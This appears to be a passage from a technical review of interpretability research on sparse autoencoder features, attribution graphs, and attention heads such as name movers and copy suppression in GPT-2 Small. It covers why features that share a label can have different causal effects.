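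Researchers sometimes merge repeated features to make an attribution graph readable. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) groups similar features from different layers into "supernodes". It measures similarity by comparing the hidden states in which the features are active, so features with quite different effects could end up in the same supernode.

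### Retraining with another seed

SAE training starts from random weights, so a different random seed can lead to different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two SAEs trained on one layer of Pythia 160M with the same data in the same order. Paulo and Belrose matched the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

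Many of the unshared features were still easy to interpret. One feature, for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, had a label that scored 0.865 on detection. Its nearest available partner in the other SAE, however, was for characters inside longer words. Closely matched pairs tended to have matching labels. For example, both labels in one pair with an alignment of 0.97 described adverbs of frequency such as "often".

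Some of the matches between layers in Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, may come from a shared seed. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had initialised every SAE in the collection with the same one.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Masking many of these unstable features hurt the model's predictions only slightly, while masking far fewer stable features did much more damage.

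Taken together, though, the unstable features from different seeds covered much the same region of activation space. Similarly, we can describe a position on a map by how far north and east it is, or by how far north-east and north-west, and both pairs of axes cover the same map. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this result in a toy model, where SAEs recovered a shared plane but not the individual features that lay in it.

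Unstable features that share a label may split one function arbitrarily among themselves, and ablating the whole group would be more informative than ablating any one of them. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of the labels for stable ones, so a group labelled with a word fragment would be a good candidate for group ablation.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested causal roles directly in image models. Li ablated a feature from one SAE, separately ablated its match from another seed, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change. The pass rate was 12% in layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% in layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70% in layer 11 of DINOv2 using SAEs with half as many features. Of the 512 pairs in DINOv2 layer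 6 with encoder and decoder cosines both above 0.7, 208 failed.

Two features can fail even if they add exactly the same direction. At the layer where the ablation takes place, the error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine of the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine of the two features' activations across the images, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall activation sizes. If $c = 1$ and $r = 1$ but $\rho = 0.8$, the error is 0.4, well above the limit of 0.25. This formula wrongly predicted the result at the output for at most 1.3% of pairs in the first set of test images.

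So a new seed can produce a redundant copy, a feature with the same direction but a different effect, or no counterpart. Li also asked whether features that pass the test keep their names, but too few features could be named from the available object annotations to answer this. No comparable result for labels in language models settles the question either.

### Broad summaries of a few texts

Features can share a name even when the SAE has separated them well, because a labelling model given only a few dozen excerpts may summarise them too broadly.

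Tian and colleagues encountered this problem when generating their test texts. Adding a feature's automatic label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate it. They attributed this to labels that are "sometimes overly general and imprecise", and left the labels out.

A good detection score doesn't rule out the problem. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, and some labels still scored highly. Few of the features reappeared with a new seed.

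When features share a name because the label is broad, we should expect them to have different targets, since they may have nothing in common beyond a loose description of their inputs. Broad labelling is the easiest of the five causes to fix.

### Features for a single word

When two features share a label but have different effects, the label may be too vague. Cho and colleagues largely avoided this problem by studying single-token features, each of which is active mainly on one vocabulary item and its variants, such as "Manhattan" and "MANHATTAN". The correct label for such a feature is the word itself, but only 64% of the automatic labels for these features in GPT-2 Small contained it.

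The study covered 3.9 million features from six models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The SAEs came from three families, which differ in training data, dictionary size and training method. The first consists of Gemma Scope and a similar set for GPT-2, the second is Llama Scope, and the third is a community collection called BatchTopK.

For the ablations, Cho and colleagues selected features whose decoder rows pointed unusually clearly towards the embedding of one token (the vector the model starts from when it reads that token). In Llama Scope, all 2,872 features selected this way were active on their token at least once in 4,096 passages. This check is lenient, since a feature could pass it while being active mostly on something else.

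They then ablated each feature wherever it was active, measured the change in its token's logit, and compared it with the change from ablating random features of similar activity. The logit fell significantly more than in these controls in 178 of 208 conditions, where each condition was one layer of one model with one family of SAEs. The last column below gives the share of features whose token stayed within about twice its previous rank when read with the logit lens at the same layer.

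| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Median change in logit | Token roughly kept its rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 70.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 90.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68.4% |
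| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 95.5% |

Most of the median effects are tiny, though some features have much larger effects. The measure is also narrow. For a feature active on "Manhattan", it tests only whether the model becomes less likely to write "Manhattan" again, but the feature might matter more for predicting "skyline".

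The effects of ablation varied widely with layer depth. In Gemma 2 2B, ablations in the last quarter of the layers changed the token's logit 13 to 30 times as much as those in the first quarter. Across the smaller Gemma models, early ablations caused 4 to 16 times more disruption in the layers that followed. The logit pattern did not hold in Llama 3.1 8B, where the average drop was 1.83 in layer 1 and only 0.11 in layer 30.

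Cho and colleagues conclude that causal differences are larger between SAE families than between model sizes. They call the Llama Scope features locally redundant because the features' tokens nearly always kept their rank. They also found that ablating these features significantly disrupted later layers from only about a third of starting layers, compared with 92 to 100% for Gemma Scope and BatchTopK.

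The table supports this conclusion only in part. Llama Scope appears only with the two Llama-based models, so we can't separate the effect of the SAE family from that of the model. Its features in Llama 3.1 8B also caused the largest median drop, about 120 times the drop in DeepSeek-R1 8B, which has the same size and SAE family. "Redundant" here means that the token kept its rank, even though its score often fell.

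Comparisons within one model are cleaner. In Gemma 3 1B, the median drop was nine times as large with BatchTopK as with Gemma Scope. In Gemma 2 2B, the drop was only twice as large with BatchTopK, about the same as the difference between the 2B and 9B models under Gemma Scope. Among 627 pairs of features for the same token in the same layer, the BatchTopK feature disrupted later layers nearly twice as much on average as the Gemma Scope feature.

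The two families use different rules for deciding which features stay active, but something else in the training probably explains the gap. When Cho and colleagues compared community SAEs of the same width that differed in this rule, features from the SAEs with a rule like Gemma Scope's had the larger effect.

How much the family matters also depends on the word. For code and mathematics tokens in Gemma 2 2B, the number of later layers a feature affected differed by at most two between the two families in 93% of pairs. For function words, this was true of only 29% of pairs. In each of the 13 layers where both families had a feature for "operatorname", a command for typesetting mathematics, the two features affected the same number of later layers. Yet in one of those layers, they were labeled "mathematical operators and functions" and "the string operatorname".

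The features for "al" in layer 22 show the reverse. The Gemma Scope feature is labeled "the word et" and the BatchTopK feature is labeled "et al. citation abbreviation", which a reader could easily take for the same thing. Ablating the Gemma Scope feature lowered the logit of "al" by 0.38, while ablating the BatchTopK feature lowered it by 2.72, about seven times as much. The Gemma Scope label also suggests that the feature may be active on "et", before "al" appears.

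Even when we know the exact word, we don't know how strongly a feature affects the output, or whether it does so directly or through later layers. The sign of the effect was more consistent, with 88% of the ablations in Llama Scope lowering the token's logit. This is partly because Cho and colleagues chose features whose decoder rows already pointed towards the token.

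## Features that detect a concept and features that produce it

The best-documented difference in causal role is between features that are active when the model reads a word and features that make the model write it. A labelling model that sees only the texts that activate each feature might label both kinds "hair", because a feature that is active on the word "hair" and one that is active just before it will both activate in texts about hair.

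### Scoring a feature's input and output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give each SAE feature two scores. Both start from a list $\ell$ of the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for the feature's decoder row. The input score compares this list with the tokens that activate the feature. For 20 to 100 sentences from Neuronpedia, they note the token in each sentence on which the feature is most active. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, the input score is

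$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

A score of 1 means that the feature always peaks on tokens from its own list.

The output score tests whether steering the feature makes the model produce tokens from the list. Arad and colleagues give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the highest activation of any feature at that point. They add ten times this amount to the activation of the feature they are testing. Let $\ell^*$ be the token from the list that ranks highest in the model's predictions, $r$ its rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. They then compute

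$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r(\ell^*)}{|V|}\right) p(\ell^*) \qquad \text{and} \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

When a token ranks near the top, the bracketed term is almost 1, so the output score is roughly how much steering increases the token's probability.

Two of their features show the contrast:

| | "primary" feature | "hair" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 8 | 22 |
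| Top tokens under the logit lens | "primary", "Primary", "PRIMARY" | "hair", "Hair", "hairs" |
| Input score | 0.82 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.81 |
| Moderate steering after "She saw a" | a teacher, with no mention of "primary" | "her hair a mess, but her hair was hers" |
| Strong steering | repeats "school" | repeats "hair" |

The "hair" feature has an input score of zero, so it never peaks on the word "hair" in the sampled sentences. It may activate on words that tend to come before "hair", in which case the texts that activate it would look much like those that activate a hair detector.

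The "primary" feature does change the output if experimenters amplify it enough. The model then repeats "school", as though the word "primary" had just appeared in the text. An effect vector covers the whole vocabulary and would include the rise in "school", but the output score counts only the tokens that the logit lens lists for the feature. The score measures whether a feature's effect agrees with the logit lens, so a feature with a large effect on other tokens can still score near zero.

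### How the scores change with depth

Arad and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, 6,800 in all. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Hardly any features scored high on both.

The few that did tended to detect one word and produce another that often follows it. One feature in layer 18 of the 2B model has "contact" at the top of its list, an input score of 0.87 and an output score of 0.22. Steering it made the model write "lenses" over and over. A feature for "missions" produced "statement", and one for "have" produced "been". These words are also on the features' lists, but further down. Using a standard measure of how often two words occur together, Arad and colleagues found that features with input scores of at least 0.1 tended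 to produce words that go with their top token, whatever their output scores. So even a feature with a high output score can mainly serve to pass on to later layers which word has just appeared.

Features in the middle layers mostly scored low on both measures, but they may still have a function. A feature that responds to sarcasm, for example, may have a low input score because sarcasm has no characteristic token. A feature that works by activating later features may have a low output score because steering it after "In my experience," doesn't promote any particular token. Calling every feature either a detector or a producer would therefore misdescribe a large part of the network.

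Arad and colleagues chose features at random instead of comparing features with the same label, so we also can't use their sample to estimate how often such features play different causal roles. The sample does suggest that two Gemma features with the same label are more likely to differ in this way if one is from an early layer and the other from a late layer than if both are from the same layer.

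### Does the output score find better features for steering?

If the distinction is useful, features with high output scores should be better at steering. Arad and colleagues steered each feature while the model continued 50 neutral openings, and counted how many tokens from the feature's list appeared in each continuation. The average across all features was 0.5 to 0.6. It rose by about 0.4 when they dropped features with output scores below 0.01, about 60% of the sample, and reached 1.1 to 1.4 with a cutoff of 0.9. Dropping the same number of features at random made no significant difference.

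Depth explains part of the gain, since features in later layers already averaged about 0.8 without filtering. The test is also somewhat circular because the output score and the measure of success both count tokens from the same list.

AxBench, a steering benchmark built by Wu and colleagues, is more independent. It pairs SAE features with written descriptions of concepts, and a language model judges the steered answers, giving separate scores from 0 to 2 for including the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. The results below are for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights on examples of the concept, and ReFT-r1 learns a direction from labelled examples.

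| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| SAE features, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE features, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is right if we compare their best results with the original ones. But their own rerun already scored much higher before they filtered anything. Against that rerun, the filter multiplied the score by 1.9 in layer 20 and only 1.2 in layer 31. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain the higher starting point. Another possible reason is that they chose a steering strength for each concept, whereas AxBench used one strength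 for all features, according to Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*

The comparison with LoRA and ReFT-r1 also favors SAEs. The filtered averages leave out every concept whose feature failed the filter, while the other methods were evaluated on all the concepts. Someone who needs to steer a particular concept may find that the filter removed its feature.

Later results for the output score are mixed. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that choosing features by output score helped less, in all three models tested, than choosing them by how much they change the model's confidence in its tokens. In *From Input to Output* (2026), a judge model chose features based on descriptions of both their inputs and their effects. The experiment used 500 concepts from AxBench and layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and measured steering scores while varying how many features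 the filter kept. The judge's choices did 30.5% better than those made by output score and 23.2% better than no filter. These figures imply that filtering by output score did about 6% worse than not filtering.

Jørgensen and Hansen's own experiment is a harder problem for the distinction, because they chose features mainly by which inputs activated them. They matched features in Gemma 2 9B to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts. A feature matched "baseball" if it was active on a large enough share of tokens in posts with that tag and seldom reached that share in other posts. Steering with the best matches came close to LoRA's score on several forums. The full method also removed features with low output scores, but skipping that step made only a modest difference. Jørgensen and Hansen were surprised that features chosen by correlation had such clear effects.

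The two findings may be compatible. A high input score requires a feature to peak on particular tokens, such as "primary", while the Stack Exchange method selects features that stay active through much of a post on a topic. A model in the middle of a text about baseball will usually go on writing about baseball, so a feature that tracks the topic could easily promote it as well. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the 50 best matches for each forum and required a tag to appear on at least 50 posts, so their result applies to unusually good matches for common topics. Within that limit, it shows that a feature's inputs can help predict its effects.

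### Reading the encoder and decoder separately

Arad and colleagues take the token list for both scores from the decoder. Liu and Deng, in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, examine the encoder too. A model has an embedding matrix $W_E$, which contains the vector for each token it can read, and an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which converts the final residual stream into logits. For feature $i$, they compute

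$$l_E^i = W_{\text{enc}}^{(\cdot,i)}\, W_E^{\top} \qquad \text{and} \qquad l_U^i = \mathrm{FinalNorm}\big(W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}\big)\, W_U$$

FinalNorm is the rescaling that the model applies just before it computes logits. The vector $l_E^i$ has a high value for each token whose embedding would help activate the feature. The vector $l_U^i$ is the ordinary logit lens.

Liu and Deng then test whether either vector picks out a coherent set of tokens. A vector passes if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and embeddings and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. A judge model that saw only the top five tokens agreed with this test on 90 to 94% of clear passes and clear failures. The cutoffs come from the median feature in one reference layer, so the exact pass rates are somewhat arbitrary, but they changed with depth in similar ways under a range of cutoffs.

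In Llama 3.1 8B, many features in the first few layers pass on the encoder side, but almost none do after the first third of the model. On the decoder side, almost no features pass in the first layers, but more than half pass in the last. Early features therefore recognise tokens without promoting any coherent set of tokens, and late features do the reverse.

The contrast is much weaker in Gemma 2. On both sides, about a quarter of features pass on average, with more at the beginning and end of the model than in the middle. The contrast is weaker because Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, and because a feature's encoder column and decoder row point in similar directions, with an average cosine of about 0.8 in the 9B model. As a result, the logit lens can make a direction that means "the model has just read 'primary'" look like a direction for writing "primary".

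This also affects how we should interpret the input score. Arad and colleagues knew that the logit lens can be unreliable in early layers, but pointed out that many features have coherent token lists and high input scores even in layers 0 and 1. In Gemma, though, such a list may only show which token the feature detects. In early layers of Llama, where decoder rows seldom match any coherent set of tokens, even an obvious detector would probably get a low input score. Arad and colleagues tested only Gemma models, and an input score based on the encoder would be better for Llama.

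Liu and Deng used ablation to check the decoder side. In each of 16 layers, eight from Gemma 2 9B and eight from Llama 3.1 8B, they took up to 100 features that had passed the coherence test. They ablated each feature at the point in a text where it was most active and measured the change in the logit of its top token. They did the same with a comparison feature that had failed the test, had a decoder row of similar length and was active at the same position. The feature that had passed caused the larger change in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for features that had passed and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the comparison features.

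These results show that the logit lens often identifies a token that the feature affects. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because Liu and Deng measured both effects on the top token of the feature that had passed, and there was no particular reason to expect the comparison feature to affect that token. They also measured the change in all the next-token probabilities, which was again far larger for the features that had passed. But those features were at their peak activation, while the comparison features only had to be active, so ablating a comparison feature may have removed a much smaller vector even though the decoder rows had similar lengths.

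In Gemma's early layers, a feature can change a token's logit and still have an output score near zero, because the output score depends on probability. Ablating features in layer 5 changed the logit of the top token by a median of 1.36, yet Arad and colleagues found output scores near zero at that depth. If "primary" has a probability of 1 in 100,000, raising its logit by 1.36 multiplies its odds by $e^{1.36} \approx 3.9$, which still leaves a probability of about 4 in 100,000. Liu and Deng also report the change without its sign, so some of these features may make their token less likely.

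Ablation can't test the encoder side in the same way, because it tells us nothing about the inputs that activated a feature.

### Features that direct attention

About three-quarters of the features in Gemma, and a slightly larger share in Llama, fail the decoder test. Liu and Deng investigated whether some of these features instead influence where the next layer's attention heads get their information.

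An attention head computes a query and a key at every position. It attends strongly from one position to an earlier one when the later position's query matches the earlier position's key. In "Mary lost her keys, so she", a feature active at "she" could alter the query there and so change which earlier words the head draws on. A feature active at "Mary" could alter the key there and make later words more likely to attend to "Mary". Neither feature has to promote a recognisable token to do this.

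To find such features, Liu and Deng multiply each decoder row by the head's query and key matrices. If the results are $q_i$ for feature $i$ and $k_j$ for feature $j$, the score between them in a head of dimension $d_{\text{head}}$ is

$$s_{i,j} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

They then convert these scores into shares of attention, using the same formula a model uses. A feature counts as a "query specialist" if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its attention would go to ten other features. It counts as a "key hub" if the ten features that attend to it most would give it, on average, more than 25% of their attention.

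By this measure, 54% of features in Gemma 2 9B are query specialists, compared with 10% in Llama 3.1 8B. Key hubs are much rarer, at 6% and 1%. These shares depend heavily on the cutoffs. The calculation also spreads attention across every feature in the dictionary at once, but only a small number are active in a real text. The SAEs for Llama had twice as many features, which may be why a smaller share of them reached the cutoffs.

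The ablations are better evidence. Removing a query specialist changed the predicted head's attention more than removing a comparison feature did in 93 to 100% of pairs, and removing a key hub did so in 88 to 98%. The same caution about peak activation applies, but the typical differences were large, from 43 to more than 2,000 times for query specialists and 9 to 37 times for key hubs.

Some features may both detect a concept and produce it. In most layers of Gemma, features with coherent tokens had weaker links to attention than other features, but the two groups overlapped heavily. In early layers of Llama, features that recognise particular tokens could have stronger links to attention than the rest. Two features labelled "people's names" might therefore be active on the same words, with one making a name more likely to appear next and the other helping the model attend back to a name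 from later pronouns. The output score would probably measure only the first effect.

### Reading, planning and saying a word

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) labels features that detect a concept and features that produce it differently in Anthropic's attribution graphs. It uses "say X" for features that promote a particular token or group of tokens, and ordinary names such as "Digital" for features that respond to a word. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a transcoder in which each feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers. The researchers label features by hand, using the texts that activate each feature, the tokens it promotes and its links to other features.

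*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". In the graph, a group of "capital" features activates a "say a capital" group, which activates "say Austin". Another path leads from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin".

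The researchers tested the graph by setting each feature group's activations to a negative multiple of their original values. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. If "capital" and "say a capital" were both labeled just "capital", an overseer who saw only the labels would miss that the first group comes before the second and helps activate it.

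The distinction between detecting and producing a concept was less clear when the model completed a poem. The prompt supplied a first line ending in "grab it", and the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, and they later activated separate "say 'rabbit'" features just before the final word. Suppressing the early "rabbit" features changed both the ending and words earlier in the line. When Lindsey and colleagues injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. Steering these features had an effect only when applied at the line break.

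The "green" feature is also active on the word "green" and its misspellings in many ordinary texts. A label based on activations would therefore describe it as a detector for the word, and in those texts it may be one. At a line break in a poem, the same feature helps determine a word that the model will write several tokens later. The output score measures effects only on the next token, so it would miss this effect.

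A single feature can also combine detection and production. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has a feature that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The feature directly promotes answers ending in 5, and it also activates other features that represent sums ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues first mistook it for one of these sum features because of the numbers that came next in the texts that activated it. They found the mistake by plotting its activity on all 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100. Few concepts can be checked so completely, and Ameisen and colleagues expect labelling errors to be worse among dozens of similar features for refusal.

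Every feature has an input side and an output side, and here each has a clear but different description. It is convenient to call a feature a "detector" when only its input side matches the concept in the label, and a "producer" when only its output side does.

### Grouping similar features by hand

The boxes in these diagrams usually stand for several features. Even after Ameisen and colleagues prune a graph, it often contains hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links, so they combine related features into the "supernodes" described earlier. For example, they asked the 18-layer model they used for most tests to complete the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. All three had positive links to the same later features, so treating them as one unit made sense for that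 prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues may group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar links, depending on what they want to explain. They generally look for features that promote each other and affect later features in the same direction, which should exclude features that work against the rest of the group. They tried to automate the grouping, for instance by clustering decoder vectors, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

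The resulting label can make the features seem more alike than they are. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during". They found multiple "say 'during'" features, but none was active on all twelve prompts, and features became more specific as the transcoder grew. Turning off one of these features might therefore have no effect on a prompt where another produces the word. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that grouping features manually probably loses information and makes it harder to study whether a mechanism generalises across prompts.

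Groups can also include features that fit the label poorly. In a graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one group contains features for Michael Jordan, features for other celebrities and a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name. They belong together because they share a relevant function in that prompt, but someone who reused the group for other prompts could be badly misled.

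Experiments on whole groups of features don't show what each feature contributes. Suppose a "say Austin" group has four features that add 3, 2, 0 and 0 to the logit of "Austin". Inhibiting the group lowers the logit, as the graph predicts, even though two of the features have no effect. Ameisen and colleagues also tried several ranges of layers for each intervention and used the one with the largest effect, which makes a positive result more likely. But Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

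Attribution graphs also leave out the main effect of attention-directing features. The graphs take the model's attention patterns as given, so they show what information the heads move but not why the heads attend where they do. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the prompt but did not show how the model had recognised the right option. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

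*Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a method meant to make grouping depend less on human judgement. The method first assigns each feature a role and then combines features with matching labels, which could keep a "capital" feature apart from a "say a capital" feature. But it assigns roles to features by applying thresholds to measurements of their activations across a set of test prompts, so two features with the same activity and different effects could still end up in the same group.

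## Units that strengthen a concept and units that suppress it

Some units respond to the same concept but push the output in opposite directions. This differs from a feature that detects "hair" and one that produces it, which have different roles but don't conflict. The clearest early example of such opposing units comes from attention heads in GPT-2 Small, where the concept is a person's name.

### Name movers and negative name movers

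*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences about two people. In one example, Mary and John have gone to a store, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the difference between the two logits (right minus wrong) averaged 3.56.

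To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues ran the model on a sentence but replaced one head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a version of the sentence with three random names. If this reduced the right name's lead in score over the wrong one, the head was supporting the right name. Three heads had a large effect of this kind: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer. They called these name mover heads. Replacing the contributions of heads 10.7 and 11.10 increased the lead, so these two normally reduce it, and they called them negative name mover heads.

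Name movers and negative name movers both attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence, but name movers promote the name and negative name movers suppress it. Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name, and checked whether that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most. The name movers passed this test more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When the sign of the output was reversed, the negative name movers passed 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. A negative name mover therefore suppresses the name it attends to as reliably as a name mover promotes it. Labelling the heads by their attention in these sentences could give all five heads the same label, "attends to the recipient's name".

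Heads like these are also easy to leave out of an explanation. Wang and colleagues built a circuit of 26 heads whose lead differed from the full model's by 0.46. A simpler circuit with no negative heads differed by only 0.1. They exposed the simpler circuit's faults by removing further heads from both it and the model, which reduced the model's performance much less.

### Copy suppression

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that "love" will come again. The head attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

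The sample came from the 5% of predictions where the head mattered most, which accounted for half of its total benefit to the model. About 80% of the sample fitted this pattern, and the weights fit it too. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, when the model is predicting a token, the head's attention scores are highest for an earlier copy of that token.

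A last test removed everything else the head does. McDougall and colleagues kept its attention only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and kept only the part of its output that lowered those tokens' own logits. They replaced the rest with averages. They then compared the change in the model's predictions with the change from averaging out the head's whole direct effect:

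$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{only copy suppression kept}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{whole head removed}}} = 76.9\%$$

Here $\overline{D}$ is the average KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This is an unusually full account of one component, but the remaining 23% is unexplained, and McDougall and colleagues can't say exactly when or how strongly the head will act in a given text.

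Head 10.7 looks like a head for names on sentences about Mary and John, but on web text it responds to any word that the model is about to repeat, such as "Adobe" or "cocaine", so its label shouldn't be limited to names. The name movers and the negative heads would share a label partly because the test sentences are so narrow.

### Why a model would keep both

One possible reason is calibration. Training penalises a model by $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose "Mary" is right in 80% of some group of sentences and "John" in the other 20%. A model that always gives "Mary" a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of

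$$-0.8\log 0.99 - 0.2\log 0.01 \approx 0.93$$

while a model that gives "Mary" 0.8 has a loss of about 0.50. Getting from 0.99 to 0.8 means cutting the lead of "Mary" by about 3.2 logits. A head that always subtracts from the favourite can therefore improve the model, even though the favourite is usually right.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative heads help the model to "hedge" in this way, and McDougall and colleagues found some support for this. Most heads in GPT-2 Small concentrate the model's probability on fewer tokens and make it more overconfident. Head 10.7 does the opposite on both measures, and stands out more than any other head. McDougall and colleagues warn that this could be a side effect of the head's actual function.

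Another theory is that head 10.7 corrects crude copying. A word that has appeared in a text is more likely to appear again, so early layers may learn simply to repeat words, and later layers may learn to reduce that repetition. This fits what we know about the head better than calibration alone does, because copy suppression acts only on words already in the text and would not correct an overconfident prediction of a new word.

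GPT-2 also uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, which tends to make it predict the token it has just read. Negative heads might offset this tendency. But McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models that use separate matrices, so the shared matrix can't fully explain it.

### What ablation does to opposed heads

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the lead fell by only 5%. Other heads had compensated. Eight of these, the "backup name movers", now had a larger effect on the output, and most of them copied names. The negative heads became less negative, and 10.7 even began to increase the lead. (This needn't mean that it was now promoting "Mary". Lowering "John" would increase the lead as well.)

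McDougall and colleagues repeated the ablation and measured how much each later head's contribution changed. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total compensation. Copy suppression acts on a name that is already being predicted, so when nothing predicts "Mary", these heads stop suppressing it. The backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and more when the name movers are removed.

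Any head that cancels part of an earlier head's output will seem to repair the damage when that earlier head is removed. This explains backup by the negative heads, at least, without appealing to dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages spare capacity. Wang and colleagues suspected that backup comes from dropout, but copy suppression also occurs in Pythia models trained without it.

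Ablation can badly distort an effect vector when other heads respond to the output of the ablated head. Suppose the name movers add 3 to the logit of "Mary" and a negative head takes away half of whatever they add, for a net gain of 1.5. Ablating the name movers removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 1.5, half of what the name movers were adding. The same happens between negative heads. Once 10.7 has lowered a word's score, 11.10 suppresses that word less, so if we ablate 10.7, 11.10 often suppresses the word more and offsets part of the change.

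*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) takes this further by treating the backup in Wang and colleagues' task as the release of a "counterweight" that was already active in the intact model. It also points out that setting a head to zero, to its average, or to its value on another text applies different doses of the same intervention. The data determine the dose, which varies from one pair of examples to the next. Estimates of self-repair are therefore hard to compare across studies that use different kinds of ablation.

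### The same input with opposite outputs

Neurons let us see the conflict directly in the weights. In older models, a neuron reads one direction, $w_{\text{in}}$, and writes another, $w_{\text{out}}$. Give both vectors length 1, let $c$ be the cosine between them, and let $p = w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$ measure how much of the first direction is present in the residual stream $x$. (This ignores the rescaling that the model applies before each MLP.) With a ReLU and a positive $p$, the neuron's activation is $p$, so it adds $p\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the stream. The amount of $w_{\text{in}}$ present afterwards is

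$$w_{\text{in}} \cdot (x + p\,w_{\text{out}}) = p + pc = p(1 + c)$$

If $p = 2$ and $c = 0.6$, the amount rises to 3.2. If $c = -0.6$, it falls to 0.8. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) calls the first kind of neuron an enrichment neuron and the second a depletion neuron.

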